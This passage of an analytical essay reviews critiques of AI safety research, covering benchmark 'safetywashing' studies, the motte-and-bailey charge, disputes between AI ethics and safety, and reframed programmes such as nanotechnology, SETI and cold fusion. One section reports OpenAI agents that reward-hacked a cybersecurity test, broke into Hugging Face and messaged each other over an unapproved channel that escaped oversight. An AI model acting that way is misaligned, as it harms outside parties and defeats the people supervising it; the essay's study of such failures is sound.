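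The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* is more suspicious of the companies, arguing that money often turns alignment work into "product development in disguise". Companies train chatbots on people's preferences between answers, which the essay compares to running focus groups. Helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty are sensible aims for a product, and much easier to specify than values that would prevent a catastrophe. The essay also complains that such training rewards answers that sound good. Some of the written principles Anthropic used to train Claude called for the response that "indicates" or "implies" that the system had good goals, and a system could satisfy them by saying the right things.

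The essay does not ask anyone to stop, and it concedes that a company might both sell a product and prevent harm, and that many people worried about extinction have similar complaints. Its main evidence is that alignment methods suit products too well for this to be a coincidence. The fit was not a coincidence, because Amodei had deliberately looked for projects that would be worth doing even for someone who did not care about the long term, and such work will often have commercial uses. A method can help to sell a chatbot and also make a later system safer. But if a company would do the work anyway, the work's popularity is no evidence that anyone has become safer, and somebody has to measure safety separately.

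The essay's other argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that excited talk about superhuman machines encourages people to give AI systems access to power grids, money or important decisions. In every story about an AI catastrophe, people have already given AI systems that kind of access. None of the five problems addresses whether a robot should have the job at all.

### Safety benchmarks that measure ability

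*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, 2024) compared 26 chat models to check whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from how capable a model is. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and put them all on the same scale.
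2. They found the weighted combination of these scores on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

The measure of agreement, Spearman's correlation, is 100 per cent when two rankings are identical and −100 per cent when one is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of two adjacent models, it is 90 per cent. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40 per cent low. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other.

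| Supposed subject | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable supervision | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Alignment with people's preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Resisting tricks that people wrote to get harmful answers | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
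| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Higher scores mean safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse. Scores on about half the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A company could improve its score on any of those by training a larger model, and then announce progress on safety.

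"Concrete Problems" had proposed testing whether a system's confidence matches how often it is right, but the result can depend on the formula used. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent. Suppose one model is always 90 per cent confident and is right 90 per cent of the time, and another is always 60 per cent confident and is right 60 per cent of the time. Both have zero calibration error, but the Brier score adds a second term, c(1 − c), where c is the confidence. This gives the first model a score of 0.09 and the second 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the first model does better only because it is right more often.

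In their NeurIPS paper, Ren and colleagues criticized the philosophers as harshly as the benchmarks. They put Russell's point about omitted variables under the heading "Dubious Intuitive Arguments" and concluded that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm for guiding ML safety research". They used "alignment theory" to mean long chains of verbal reasoning about which research would help, and exempted speculation that identifies new kinds of failure, such as the work on corrigibility. They advised researchers to work on problems that larger models will not solve by themselves.

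The result for scalable supervision is weaker than it looks. QuALITY tests whether a model understands a long text. Researchers had used it in supervision experiments to test whether a person who has not read the text can get the right answer with a model's help. A model's own score does not measure that, so Ren and colleagues were right that the score is no evidence of better supervision, but they did not show that the experiments were worthless.

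Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an online summary of the paper, raised a more general problem. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two could rise together even if ability does nothing for safety. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation with ability by choosing different models. A co-author of the paper agreed that the correlations do not show a causal connection and might not hold for later models. According to the summary, TruthfulQA had been less closely tied to ability among weaker models. For the same reason, the method cannot answer Soares's objection. He expected good behaviour to improve with ability up to a point and then fail, and a ranking of models from before that point would look reassuring.

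Later studies support the general suspicion but cast doubt on the individual numbers. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently, so two companies' safety scores could measure different things. They also found that accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Ren and colleagues had warned about one part of BBQ for a similar reason.

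Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents. One of these, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are safe. On R-Judge's main score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with usable results. That score correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless correlated with it at only 0.16. The latter correlation had been 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested just nine models. Ren and colleagues used more than nine models, but the drop is a good reason not to read much into one correlation from a small group.

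The most direct evidence of dilution comes from *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks. It classified 170 as tests for known risks with triggers chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of harmful requests. Only two looked for failures that nobody had foreseen. Just 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, so on most of the others a rude remark and instructions for a weapon could each count as one failure. Most of the tests therefore ignore severity, even though the field began with concern about the worst possible outcome. However, the review defined safety broadly, and many of the benchmarks' creators were never trying to prevent extinction.

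### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them, so the 2016 paper's account of reward hacking fits them well. Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, suffered the side effects. Amodei and colleagues had already suggested isolating agents from the source of their reward, and had warned that isolation would not catch every bug.

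Some of the ideas the paper dropped are relevant too. The agents' goal was dull, but it gave them a reason to get into other people's computers, as Omohundro and Bostrom would have predicted. The evidence on deception is less clear. The agents exchanged messages through a channel that OpenAI had not approved, and OpenAI did not connect the agents with the attack until about a week after it ended. That was a serious failure of supervision, but the agents may have escaped notice without trying to. Raji and Dobbe would probably ask who was responsible for monitoring them.

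OpenAI did get a second attempt. It contained the agents, paused some of its training and let outsiders investigate. Amodei had hoped for this kind of feedback, from a failure that people survived and could study. The incident does not refute Yudkowsky, who was talking about systems capable enough to make the first failure final. One incident also does not test the claims about rapid gains in ability or competition between developers.

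Hundreds of agents took part and cooperated with each other. The five problems and Bostrom's four premises mostly describe a single agent, so neither would lead anyone to look for this kind of cooperation. Critch's concern about many systems acting together comes closer to describing it. The investigators could read the messages these agents had sent each other, but they might learn much less from a group that was better at hiding its messages.

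## Different words for different audiences and the motte-and-bailey charge

Hendrycks left extinction mostly implicit when he wrote for machine learning researchers in 2021, but discussed it openly with newsletter readers. Choosing different words for different audiences is common and usually fine, but critics of AI safety, and some of its supporters, have said that it sometimes becomes a trick called the motte-and-bailey.

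### Shackel's castle

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel introduced the term "motte and bailey" in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). In a medieval motte-and-bailey castle, people lived in the bailey, a pleasant but lightly defended area. Under heavy attack they retreated to the motte, a mound with a dark, damp stone tower, and came out again once the attackers gave up. Shackel thought postmodernist writers defended their ideas in the same way. A writer claims that people construct reality, which is exciting but hard to defend. When a critic objects, the writer explains that people only construct their beliefs about reality, which hardly anyone would deny, and returns to the exciting claim once the critic has gone. The blogger Scott Alexander helped popularize the term and explained it again in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014).

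The charge is fair if three things are true.

1. The same speaker makes both claims.
2. One claim is stronger, so a reasonable person could accept the weaker one and reject it.
3. The speaker treats support for the weaker claim as support for the stronger one.

Shackel does not always require a single speaker. He later explained that a motte-and-bailey is a body of claims, so critics can also object when some believers defend the modest part of a doctrine while others, relying on that defense, spread the bold part. This objection works against a group with a shared creed, but people who worry about AI disagree about a great deal. If each of them had to answer for what all the others said, almost everyone would be guilty.

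Some honest practices look similar. A lecturer who leaves out details is simplifying, provided the full version supports the same conclusion. Members of a coalition can want the same thing for different reasons, as when a trade union that fears for jobs and a charity that fears extinction both support a law that makes companies test their models. This would be misleading only if the charity told people that the union's members feared extinction too.

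In "hedge drift", the author includes caveats and other people drop them, as when someone repeats the title of Turner's first power-seeking paper without the paper's warning about superintelligent agents. An essay quoted in *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* suggests that some authors may want this, because others spread the bold version while the author only has to defend the cautious one (the motte). The essay also argues that authors who expect their caveats to be dropped, and could easily prevent it, have a duty to try.

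Alignment papers themselves do seem to include caveats. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten and found that nine substantively discussed their limitations or remaining risks. The sample was tiny, and only one person classified the papers.

### Recruiting with a general argument

People on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed whether to interest newcomers in AI with a general argument that it will matter or with specific arguments about what could go wrong. One participant imagined a conversation between Alice, a safety researcher, and Bob, who does not yet care about AI. Alice says that someone could well build artificial general intelligence in the next century, and that it would have a huge impact. Bob agrees and starts to worry about racial discrimination and military AI. Alice says she is glad and suggests that he work on learning from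 human feedback, so that AI does not pursue goals nobody intended, and Bob does so.

The participant thought Alice had tricked Bob, whose own reasons should have led him to campaign against military AI. Her conclusion depends on premises that he never considered. Suppose he is 90 per cent sure that AI will matter a great deal. If it does, he sees a 50 per cent chance that unintended goals will be the main problem, and if they are, a 40 per cent chance that research on human feedback will help. He should then put the chance that all three are true at only 18 per cent.

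Bob doesn't object, so Alice never has to retreat, but the motte-and-bailey charge still applies to her. The participant thought it would be more accurate to say she had answered two different questions as if they were one. Another participant, who favoured general arguments, replied that they are a good way to begin as long as newcomers then think carefully about what will actually go wrong. Alice could have added that step in a few minutes. Since she and Bob are imaginary, the example doesn't show how often real recruiters argue this way.

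### Present harms as evidence for future ones

In another online discussion, a participant accused people who worry about extinction of deliberately blurring the difference between present and catastrophic harms to win political support on the left. The participant mentioned an introductory course that listed about a dozen other issues before AI takeover, and also claimed that safety staff at OpenAI had blurred the line between protecting the company's brand and preventing extinction because this gave them more influence. The participant linked to no evidence for the claim about OpenAI.

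Another participant agreed that some of this happened, but suggested a less sinister explanation for much of it. Researchers who worry about a distant harm cannot test it directly, so they test something similar on a small model and mention the distant harm to explain why they ran the experiment. Psychologists do much the same when they study 20 students to understand the human mind.

A present harm can be good evidence about a future one if they have the same cause. The boat that circled a lagoon, for example, was a small case of the badly chosen objectives that worried Bostrom. Hiring software that favours men from expensive universities shows that systems copy the faults in their data. That is some reason to doubt that developers control what their systems learn, but hardly any to expect the software to resist being switched off. The motte-and-bailey charge is fair when a speaker lists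 biased software, deepfakes and lost jobs and then counts everyone concerned about them as concerned about extinction, but not when the speaker explains the connection and lets listeners judge it.

Some campaigners now prefer to lead with present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not led to sustained public pressure for AI governance, partly because people avoid thinking about death and do not see how the warnings relate to their own lives. They report that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and they tested messages on 1,063 people. A campaign that follows this advice and asks for rules on jobs and mental health does not mislead anyone. But the motte-and-bailey charge would be justified if the campaign told ministers that its supporters wanted to stop the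 development of superintelligence when they had only signed a petition about chatbots and teenagers.

### Accident research by people who feared catastrophe

The motte-and-bailey charge fails against "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" because the paper did not treat support for accident research as support for Amodei's larger worry about catastrophe. Its case for studying side effects is just as strong for a reader who thinks extinction is impossible. A better complaint is that readers did not learn all the authors' reasons, which would have helped them judge why the paper listed these five problems and not others.

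Someone who quotes figures about the field can still commit the fallacy later. Anyone who cites the broad support for safety research in AI Impacts' surveys as evidence of support for work on extinction risk is counting people who may only want safer cars. Shackel uses the name "Troll's Truism" for an ambiguous statement that makes an exciting falsehood look like a trivial truth. "Most researchers want more AI safety" can mislead people in much the same way, even if the fear of extinction is justified.

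### The Superintelligence Statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI at the White House earlier that year, objected that everyone involved knew the statement was a prelude to giving global institutions a monopoly on the technology. He argued that there was no consensus for such a monopoly, and that the statement therefore created "a false appearance of consensus" for a radical and dangerous policy.

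The statement alone does not justify the charge, because Ball was predicting what people would do with the signatures. Someone can want companies to stop building superintelligence and still oppose a world body that controls it. If the organisers cite the signatures as support for such a body, Ball will have been right. He already has a point that the statement leaves out who would enforce a ban in every country able to build the technology, and people could sign without agreeing on that.

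Raymond Arnold, who announced the test version of the Alignment Forum in 2018, called such concerns "totally reasonable", although he thinks humanity is in serious danger and wants large political changes. In *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* he describes a similar worry about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The motte is the claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. A reader who accepts this may feel pressed to also accept Yudkowsky's whole way of thinking about the problem, or a huge regulatory bureaucracy that fails to solve it. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues avoided much milder claims because they sounded speculative, so what counts as the modest position depends heavily on who is arguing.

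Arnold has no complete solution. He would like people who gather support for simple statements to admit that others may stretch them, and to try to prevent it. In return, he asks those who agree with a statement but distrust where it may lead to be somewhat patient. He also thinks campaigners should state their bold claims openly, and credits MIRI with doing so fairly consistently, for example by saying that governments should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres. Anyone who says that is hard to accuse of hiding in the motte, but is also likely to put off potential allies.

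### What insiders and outsiders hear

People can also mislead each other unintentionally, because the same words mean different things inside and outside a community. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, studies the people who call their work AI safety. It describes them as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and examines their web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Members call expanding their community "field-building", according to UC Santa Cruz (2025), which hosted a talk by Ahmed.

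Ahmed and her colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student interested in the ethics of technology. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, chooses a career in reducing AI risk and takes a job building language models. The student realises only afterwards that the community that shaped these decisions is also influencing companies, universities, journalists and governments.

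In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed explained that researchers had studied the dangers of AI for years before this community used the name "AI safety". Some had studied hiring software that discriminates, for example, or face recognition that leads the police to arrest the wrong person. An outsider would probably call both safety problems. To insiders, "AI safety" also brings to mind effective altruism, the welfare of people centuries from now and the risk of extinction. Outsiders may also assume that AI is dangerous mainly because of how people use it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points to an older idea, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener discussed in 1960, that a sufficiently capable machine might come to dominate people however they used it.

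Ahmed, a critic of the community, said on Overthink that institutions "fell for this hype", and described much of the fear as speculative. Her account of the vocabulary is still useful to readers who take the fear seriously, because it explains how a student or an official could support "AI safety" for some time before learning what most worried its advocates. It does not show that anyone planned this, and much of the evidence comes from public forums, where members of the community explain their reasons at length.

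### The accusations from AI ethics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more sweeping accusation. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. In a 2024 paper they argued that the goal of building artificial general intelligence grew out of these movements and, through them, out of twentieth-century eugenics. They also argued that people building AI talk about safety and benefiting humanity to evade responsibility for the harm their systems do now. They think nobody can properly test "safe AGI", because engineers can only test a system for safety if they know what it is for.

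*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports this accusation and the replies to it without taking sides. Defenders say that the acronym lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. The defenders are right that an idea's history cannot settle whether a machine would resist being switched off. But the charge about evading responsibility does not depend on that history, and critics can check it by looking at how a company responds to harms already reported.

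Bristow and colleagues also object to the word "alignment" because it can be a euphemism that makes present harms sound milder than they are, for example when someone describes a biased program that damages a person's job prospects or credit score as merely "misaligned". They are not accusing anyone of using the word to hide a fear of extinction. The word also suggests two well-defined things to line up, although people want different things, and a system that suits one setting may not suit another. They object to reserving "safety" for extinction as well, because this implies that discrimination by the police is not a safety matter for its victims.

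Some critics therefore think talk of ordinary harms disguises a fear of extinction, while others think talk of extinction distracts people from them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. The participant who accused safety advocates of courting the left cited it as an example of blurring the two kinds of harm, but others saw it as evidence that governments had not forgotten present harms.

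### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes them as writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Many critics made the same complaint that year, after two open letters about the dangers of advanced AI.

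Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that attention to one field could hurt or help the other. Suppose funders spend $100 million on the effects of AI, $30 million of it on safety and $70 million on ethics. If the total is fixed and safety gets another $20 million, ethics falls to $50 million. But if alarm about extinction leads funders to raise the total to $160 million and they split the extra $60 million equally, ethics rises to $100 million. Häggström, who works mainly on the safety side, cites a 2023 experiment by Friedrich in which people who had first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of tackling problems in AI ethics.

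Hoes and Gilardi ran the largest test so far, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). It consisted of three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated different effects of AI.

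Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, readers of these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the third, which had more participants, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophic ones.

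The researchers do not seem to have hoped for this result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes Hoes's announcement of the paper, which called the catastrophic scenarios "sci-fi doom". But reading five headlines is not much like following years of news coverage, and the critics were mainly worried about money and laws. A funder can still believe that biased software is harmful and give the grant to someone else.

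The limited evidence about funding does not suggest that groups working on AI's present harms suddenly lost money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the open letters, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work on present harms. However, interest in AI of every kind grew after ChatGPT, so these groups might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

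The evidence on government attention is more mixed. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. Britain's AI institute later said it would not focus on bias, but ministers justified that by the need for security and economic growth, so it is hard to blame the decision on talk of extinction.

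If the risk of extinction were imaginary, any money spent on it would be wasted, and the critics would have a case even if nobody else had lost money or attention. Whether AI ethics lost anything therefore cannot by itself settle whether the critics are right. Häggström complains that AI ethicists who call the subject a distraction rarely explain why they think the risk is negligible.

### When choosing words for an audience is fair

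People who restated AI risk for researchers can say that their views were public. Amodei gave interviews, and Hendrycks published his explanation in a newsletter anyone could read. This is good evidence that they were not trying to deceive anyone, but a researcher who read only the papers could still have missed their views.

They can also say that the problems are real, whatever their own motives. A speech recogniser that flags its likely errors is useful even to people who have never heard of Bostrom or AI risk. This is a good defence of the research but a weaker defence of the priorities behind it. A funder choosing between two useful projects may want to know that an applicant picked one because it might help prevent extinction.

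Finally, people need different places to start. A doctor uses different words with a patient than with a surgeon. In 2014, Muehlhauser wanted to drop the term "Friendly AI" partly because it made influential people stop listening. How much the speaker should disclose depends on what the listener has to decide. Someone deciding whether to study side effects mostly needs to know whether the problem is real and whether anyone can make progress on it. A student choosing a career, or a politician voting on a ban, also needs to know what the speaker fears and what they will ask for next.

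One practical check is whether speakers would mind if their audiences compared what they had been told. Hendrycks allowed his to do so. A machine learning researcher who found the newsletter would have learned why he cared about backdoors, but would have had no reason to think backdoors were less of a problem. If the unproven story about OpenAI's safety staff is true, they would have had more to fear, because colleagues who thought they were supporting work to protect the brand would have learned that it was for something else.

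## Other speculative research programmes that were reframed

Before people worried about AI did so, others had described unpopular ideas in words that scientists and funders would accept. These ideas included molecular machines, alien civilisations, cold fusion, life extension and neural networks, and most of these cases are old enough for us to see what happened next. Two concepts from the sociology of science make the cases easier to compare.

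### Boundary-work and umbrella terms

Philosophers have long argued about what separates science from everything else. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) examined how scientists draw that line when they want money, jobs or freedom from interference. In what he called "boundary-work", scientists choose to describe science by characteristics that make a rival activity look unscientific.

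One of Gieryn's examples is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who wanted more public support for science. When Tyndall compared science with religion, he said that it was useful and rested on observed facts. Engineers were rivals too, because many people believed they had built steam engines and telegraphs without much help from scientists. So when Tyndall compared science with engineering, he called it theoretical and worth studying for its own sake. He chose whichever description helped his case, but Gieryn did not think this was dishonest, since science is all of these things.

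Scientists also use boundary-work to keep people out. Phrenologists claimed to judge character from bumps on the skull, and many people in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh took them seriously. The city's anatomists objected that phrenologists' theories were too vague to test and that phrenologists cared more about popular opinion than expert opinion. The leading phrenologist, George Combe, failed to get a university chair and could not set up a phrenology section in the main British scientific association. Yet physiological psychologists, Gieryn notes, adopted some of the ideas of Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, which shows that a respectable field can absorb part of an idea and still exclude the people who promoted it.

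"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also did some mild boundary-work when it listed Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI as a "Futurist Community" and described its approach as empirical. But unlike Edinburgh's anatomists, who thought Combe was wrong, Amodei shared some of the futurists' fears.

An umbrella term is a broad label that connects many kinds of research to something society wants. Rip and Voß (2013) explain in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* that scientists use such labels to ask for money and officials use them to justify spending it. At first the label gives scientists a lot of freedom, because nobody has decided exactly what it covers. Later, funders ask what their money has produced, and researchers argue about who belongs under the umbrella. "AI safety" went through a similar argument as its meaning broadened.

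### Molecular manufacturing and nanotechnology

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by bringing molecules together in exactly the right positions. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, recalls that Drexler expected them to make space colonies and something close to immortality possible, but also warned that they could threaten life on Earth. Drexler called the subject nanotechnology, popularising a word that a Japanese engineer had coined in 1974.

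Most scientists who worked at that scale were content to call their work chemistry or materials science. This changed after Mihail Roco, an adviser at the US National Science Foundation, brought scattered projects together at a meeting in 1997. In 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which its supporters said would lead to a third industrial revolution. Research centres put "nanotechnology" in their names. Rip and Voß report that publishers had launched 18 "nano" journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010. Supporters also claimed earlier advances for the field, such as the scanning tunnelling microscope, although neither the announcement of its inventors' 1986 Nobel Prize nor their acceptance speech mentioned nanotechnology.

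The historian W. Patrick McCray puts American federal spending on nanotechnology in 2004 at almost a billion dollars. With so much money available, it mattered who could call their work nanotechnology. Rip and Voß say that the new mainstream had to exclude Drexler's project, and that people commonly dismissed it as science fiction. Drexler began to call his goal "molecular manufacturing" to distinguish it from everyone else's nanotechnology.

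Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering a new form of carbon. Smalley said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his interest in nanotechnology. In December 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News* printed their argument as an exchange of letters.

1. Smalley had argued that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. The fingers would be too fat to fit, and the atoms would stick to them.
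2. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. An assembler would position whole molecules, as enzymes do in living cells, and their atoms would stay attached to their neighbours.
3. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that nobody could use them to make steel or a crystal of silicon.
4. Drexler said that his factories would contain no enzymes. Computers would control conveyors and positioning devices, which would bring the molecules together without any liquid.
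5. Smalley said that pushing two molecules together usually causes the wrong reaction. To get the right one, a machine would need something very like an enzyme around them. He doubted that Drexler's method would work for more than a very short list of reactions.

Drexler was right that the fingers were not part of his design. Smalley's last objection was much better, because it concerned the actual design and was testable one reaction at a time. But neither man could point to experiments that settled it. Smalley also feared that talk of dangerous machines would make nanotechnology lose public support. He may have been right, but that has no bearing on whether assemblers are possible.

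Two days after the letters appeared, the U.S. Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) became law. Rawstern (2003), the editor of a nanotechnology website, complained that the House of Representatives had originally asked for a study of molecular manufacturing, including the main obstacles and how long it might take. The final Act asked instead whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves, as water molecules do when they freeze into ice. Foresight Institute's *tnt weekly deletion of mnt study from nano bill is a farce* quotes a newsletter that compared the new question to studying whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick.

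The newsletter had at first attributed the wording to politicians who did not know the difference. Mark Modzelewski, an industry spokesman, suggested that the change was deliberate. In Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, he says that neither legitimate scientists nor, in the end, Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". Foresight was Drexler's own organisation, so it had a reason to publicise the remark.

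The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) reported that self-assembly was feasible and that manufacturers already used it for materials and simple devices. It also explained that self-assembly alone could not produce very complicated objects, because the process has no way to correct its mistakes. If each join between two parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, an object with 1,000 joins will come out right about 90 per cent of the time, but one with 100,000 joins will come out right only about once in 22,000 attempts.

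The committee decided to consider Drexler's question as well, although Congress had removed it. It found that his arguments used accepted science, but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps. It concluded that the speed, accuracy and efficiency of his factories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations. The New Atlantis (2004) had claimed that politicians thought they were investing in Drexler's vision. After the committee reported, The New Atlantis noted that none of the federal money had gone to his kind of nanotechnology, not even to the basic experiments the committee wanted.

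Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, accused a "funding coalition" of narrowing the word "nanotechnology" to exclude the idea it had come from. Soft Machines' *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative* describes a stronger version, popular with his followers, in which his vision inspired the government's initiative and chemists then hijacked it. This version seems too simple, because several countries had funded research under that name before 2000, and much of it belonged to older fields that owed nothing to Drexler. But he did inspire Smalley, who then lobbied for the initiative, so Drexler probably helped to raise some of its money, though he received none of it.

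The winners did not keep all their promises either. Rip and Voß found that the early products were mostly useful but ordinary, such as coatings, dirt-repellent textiles and stronger tennis racquets. Investors began to withdraw, and governments asked researchers to show what their work was for.

### The search for extraterrestrial intelligence

Astronomers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) mostly listen for radio signals that nature would not produce. American politicians found the search easy to ridicule, and in 1978 Senator William Proxmire gave NASA's plans for it his Golden Fleece award for wasting public money.

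By 1992 NASA was ready to begin a search that would cover the whole sky by 2010 and examine about a thousand stars more closely. The Christian Science Monitor's *NASA Peers Into Space To Search for Signs Of Other Civilizations* reported that NASA had renamed the $100 million programme the High Resolution Microwave Survey, a name that described the equipment and did not mention extraterrestrial life. According to a later article in the same newspaper, NASA hoped to counter ridicule in Congress by emphasising that the technology was useful for radio astronomy in general.

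The senators knew what the programme was, and within a year Richard Bryan of Nevada proposed ending it. The Senate agreed by 77 votes to 23. The American Institute of Physics reported that this would save $12.3 million in an $87 billion bill. In the final bill Congress left $1 million, which NASA could use only to close the programme down. Bryan celebrated the end of "The Great Martian Chase", according to Nextgov's *Congress Is Quietly Nudging NASA to Look for Aliens* (2018).

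NASA had already spent $58 million developing the equipment, and astronomers kept using it in the privately funded Project Phoenix. Tarter (1994) said in *SETI Is Still Alive* that the team had completed only the first 200 of 2,600 hours of observations at the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico. Congress stopped paying for the search when it had hardly begun, so the decision is not evidence about whether there was a signal to find.

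In 2018 some members of Congress tried to bring NASA back into the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. A House bill proposed spending $10 million a year for two years to look for "technosignatures", or measurable signs of technology. These include radio signals, but also lasers and industrial pollution in a distant planet's atmosphere. The word resembles "biosignatures", the signs of life that NASA already paid astrobiologists to look for. The bill did not become law, but NASA held a workshop on technosignatures that September and has since funded some small projects.

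The new word was better than the 1992 name because it connected the search to a related subject that had funding and respectable journals. Astronomers had also discovered thousands of planets around other stars since 1993, which gave them specific places to look, so it is hard to say how much the word helped. The search kept its original aim through every change of name, and its main difficulty remains that nobody has confirmed a signal from another civilisation.

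### Cold fusion and "low-energy nuclear reactions"

In March 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. Fusion usually needs temperatures of millions of degrees. They had passed an electric current between electrodes, one made of palladium, in water containing deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They said this produced more heat than any chemical reaction could explain.

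Physicists immediately noticed that Fleischmann and Pons had not been harmed by radiation. About half of ordinary deuterium fusion reactions release a neutron, so a cell producing one watt of heat by fusion would emit nearly a trillion neutrons per second, enough to kill anyone who stayed beside it. Many laboratories tried to repeat the experiment, and most found no extra heat. By the end of the year, a panel advising the US Department of Energy had decided that the evidence did not justify a special research programme. Cold fusion became a standard example of bad science, and Gieryn discusses it as one of the boundary disputes in *Cultural Boundaries of Science*.

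A small group kept working on cold fusion and came to prefer the name "low-energy nuclear reactions". The new name helped them avoid ridicule, but it also made scientific sense. If the usual radiation was missing, perhaps the reaction was not ordinary fusion, and they needed a name that left the type of reaction open. When the Department of Energy reviewed the subject again in 2004, its reviewers disagreed about whether the extra heat was real, but most did not think the experiments had shown a nuclear reaction.

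From 2015 Google paid about 30 researchers to examine the most promising claims about cold fusion with better equipment. In 2019 they reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of it. They did not claim to have ruled it out completely, because they had struggled to get as much deuterium into the palladium as believers say is necessary. Still, this was probably the fairest test cold fusion had received, since the researchers would have been delighted to find something.

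Some research on the subject continued. In 2023 an American government agency offered eight teams a total of $10 million to look for a clear answer. Two years later some researchers from the Google project reported that using electricity to load more deuterium into a palladium target increased ordinary fusion by about 15 per cent. They started the reaction by firing deuterium at the target, and used vastly more energy than they got back. The work is respectable physics, but it does not support the 1989 claim.

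### Life extension and geroscience

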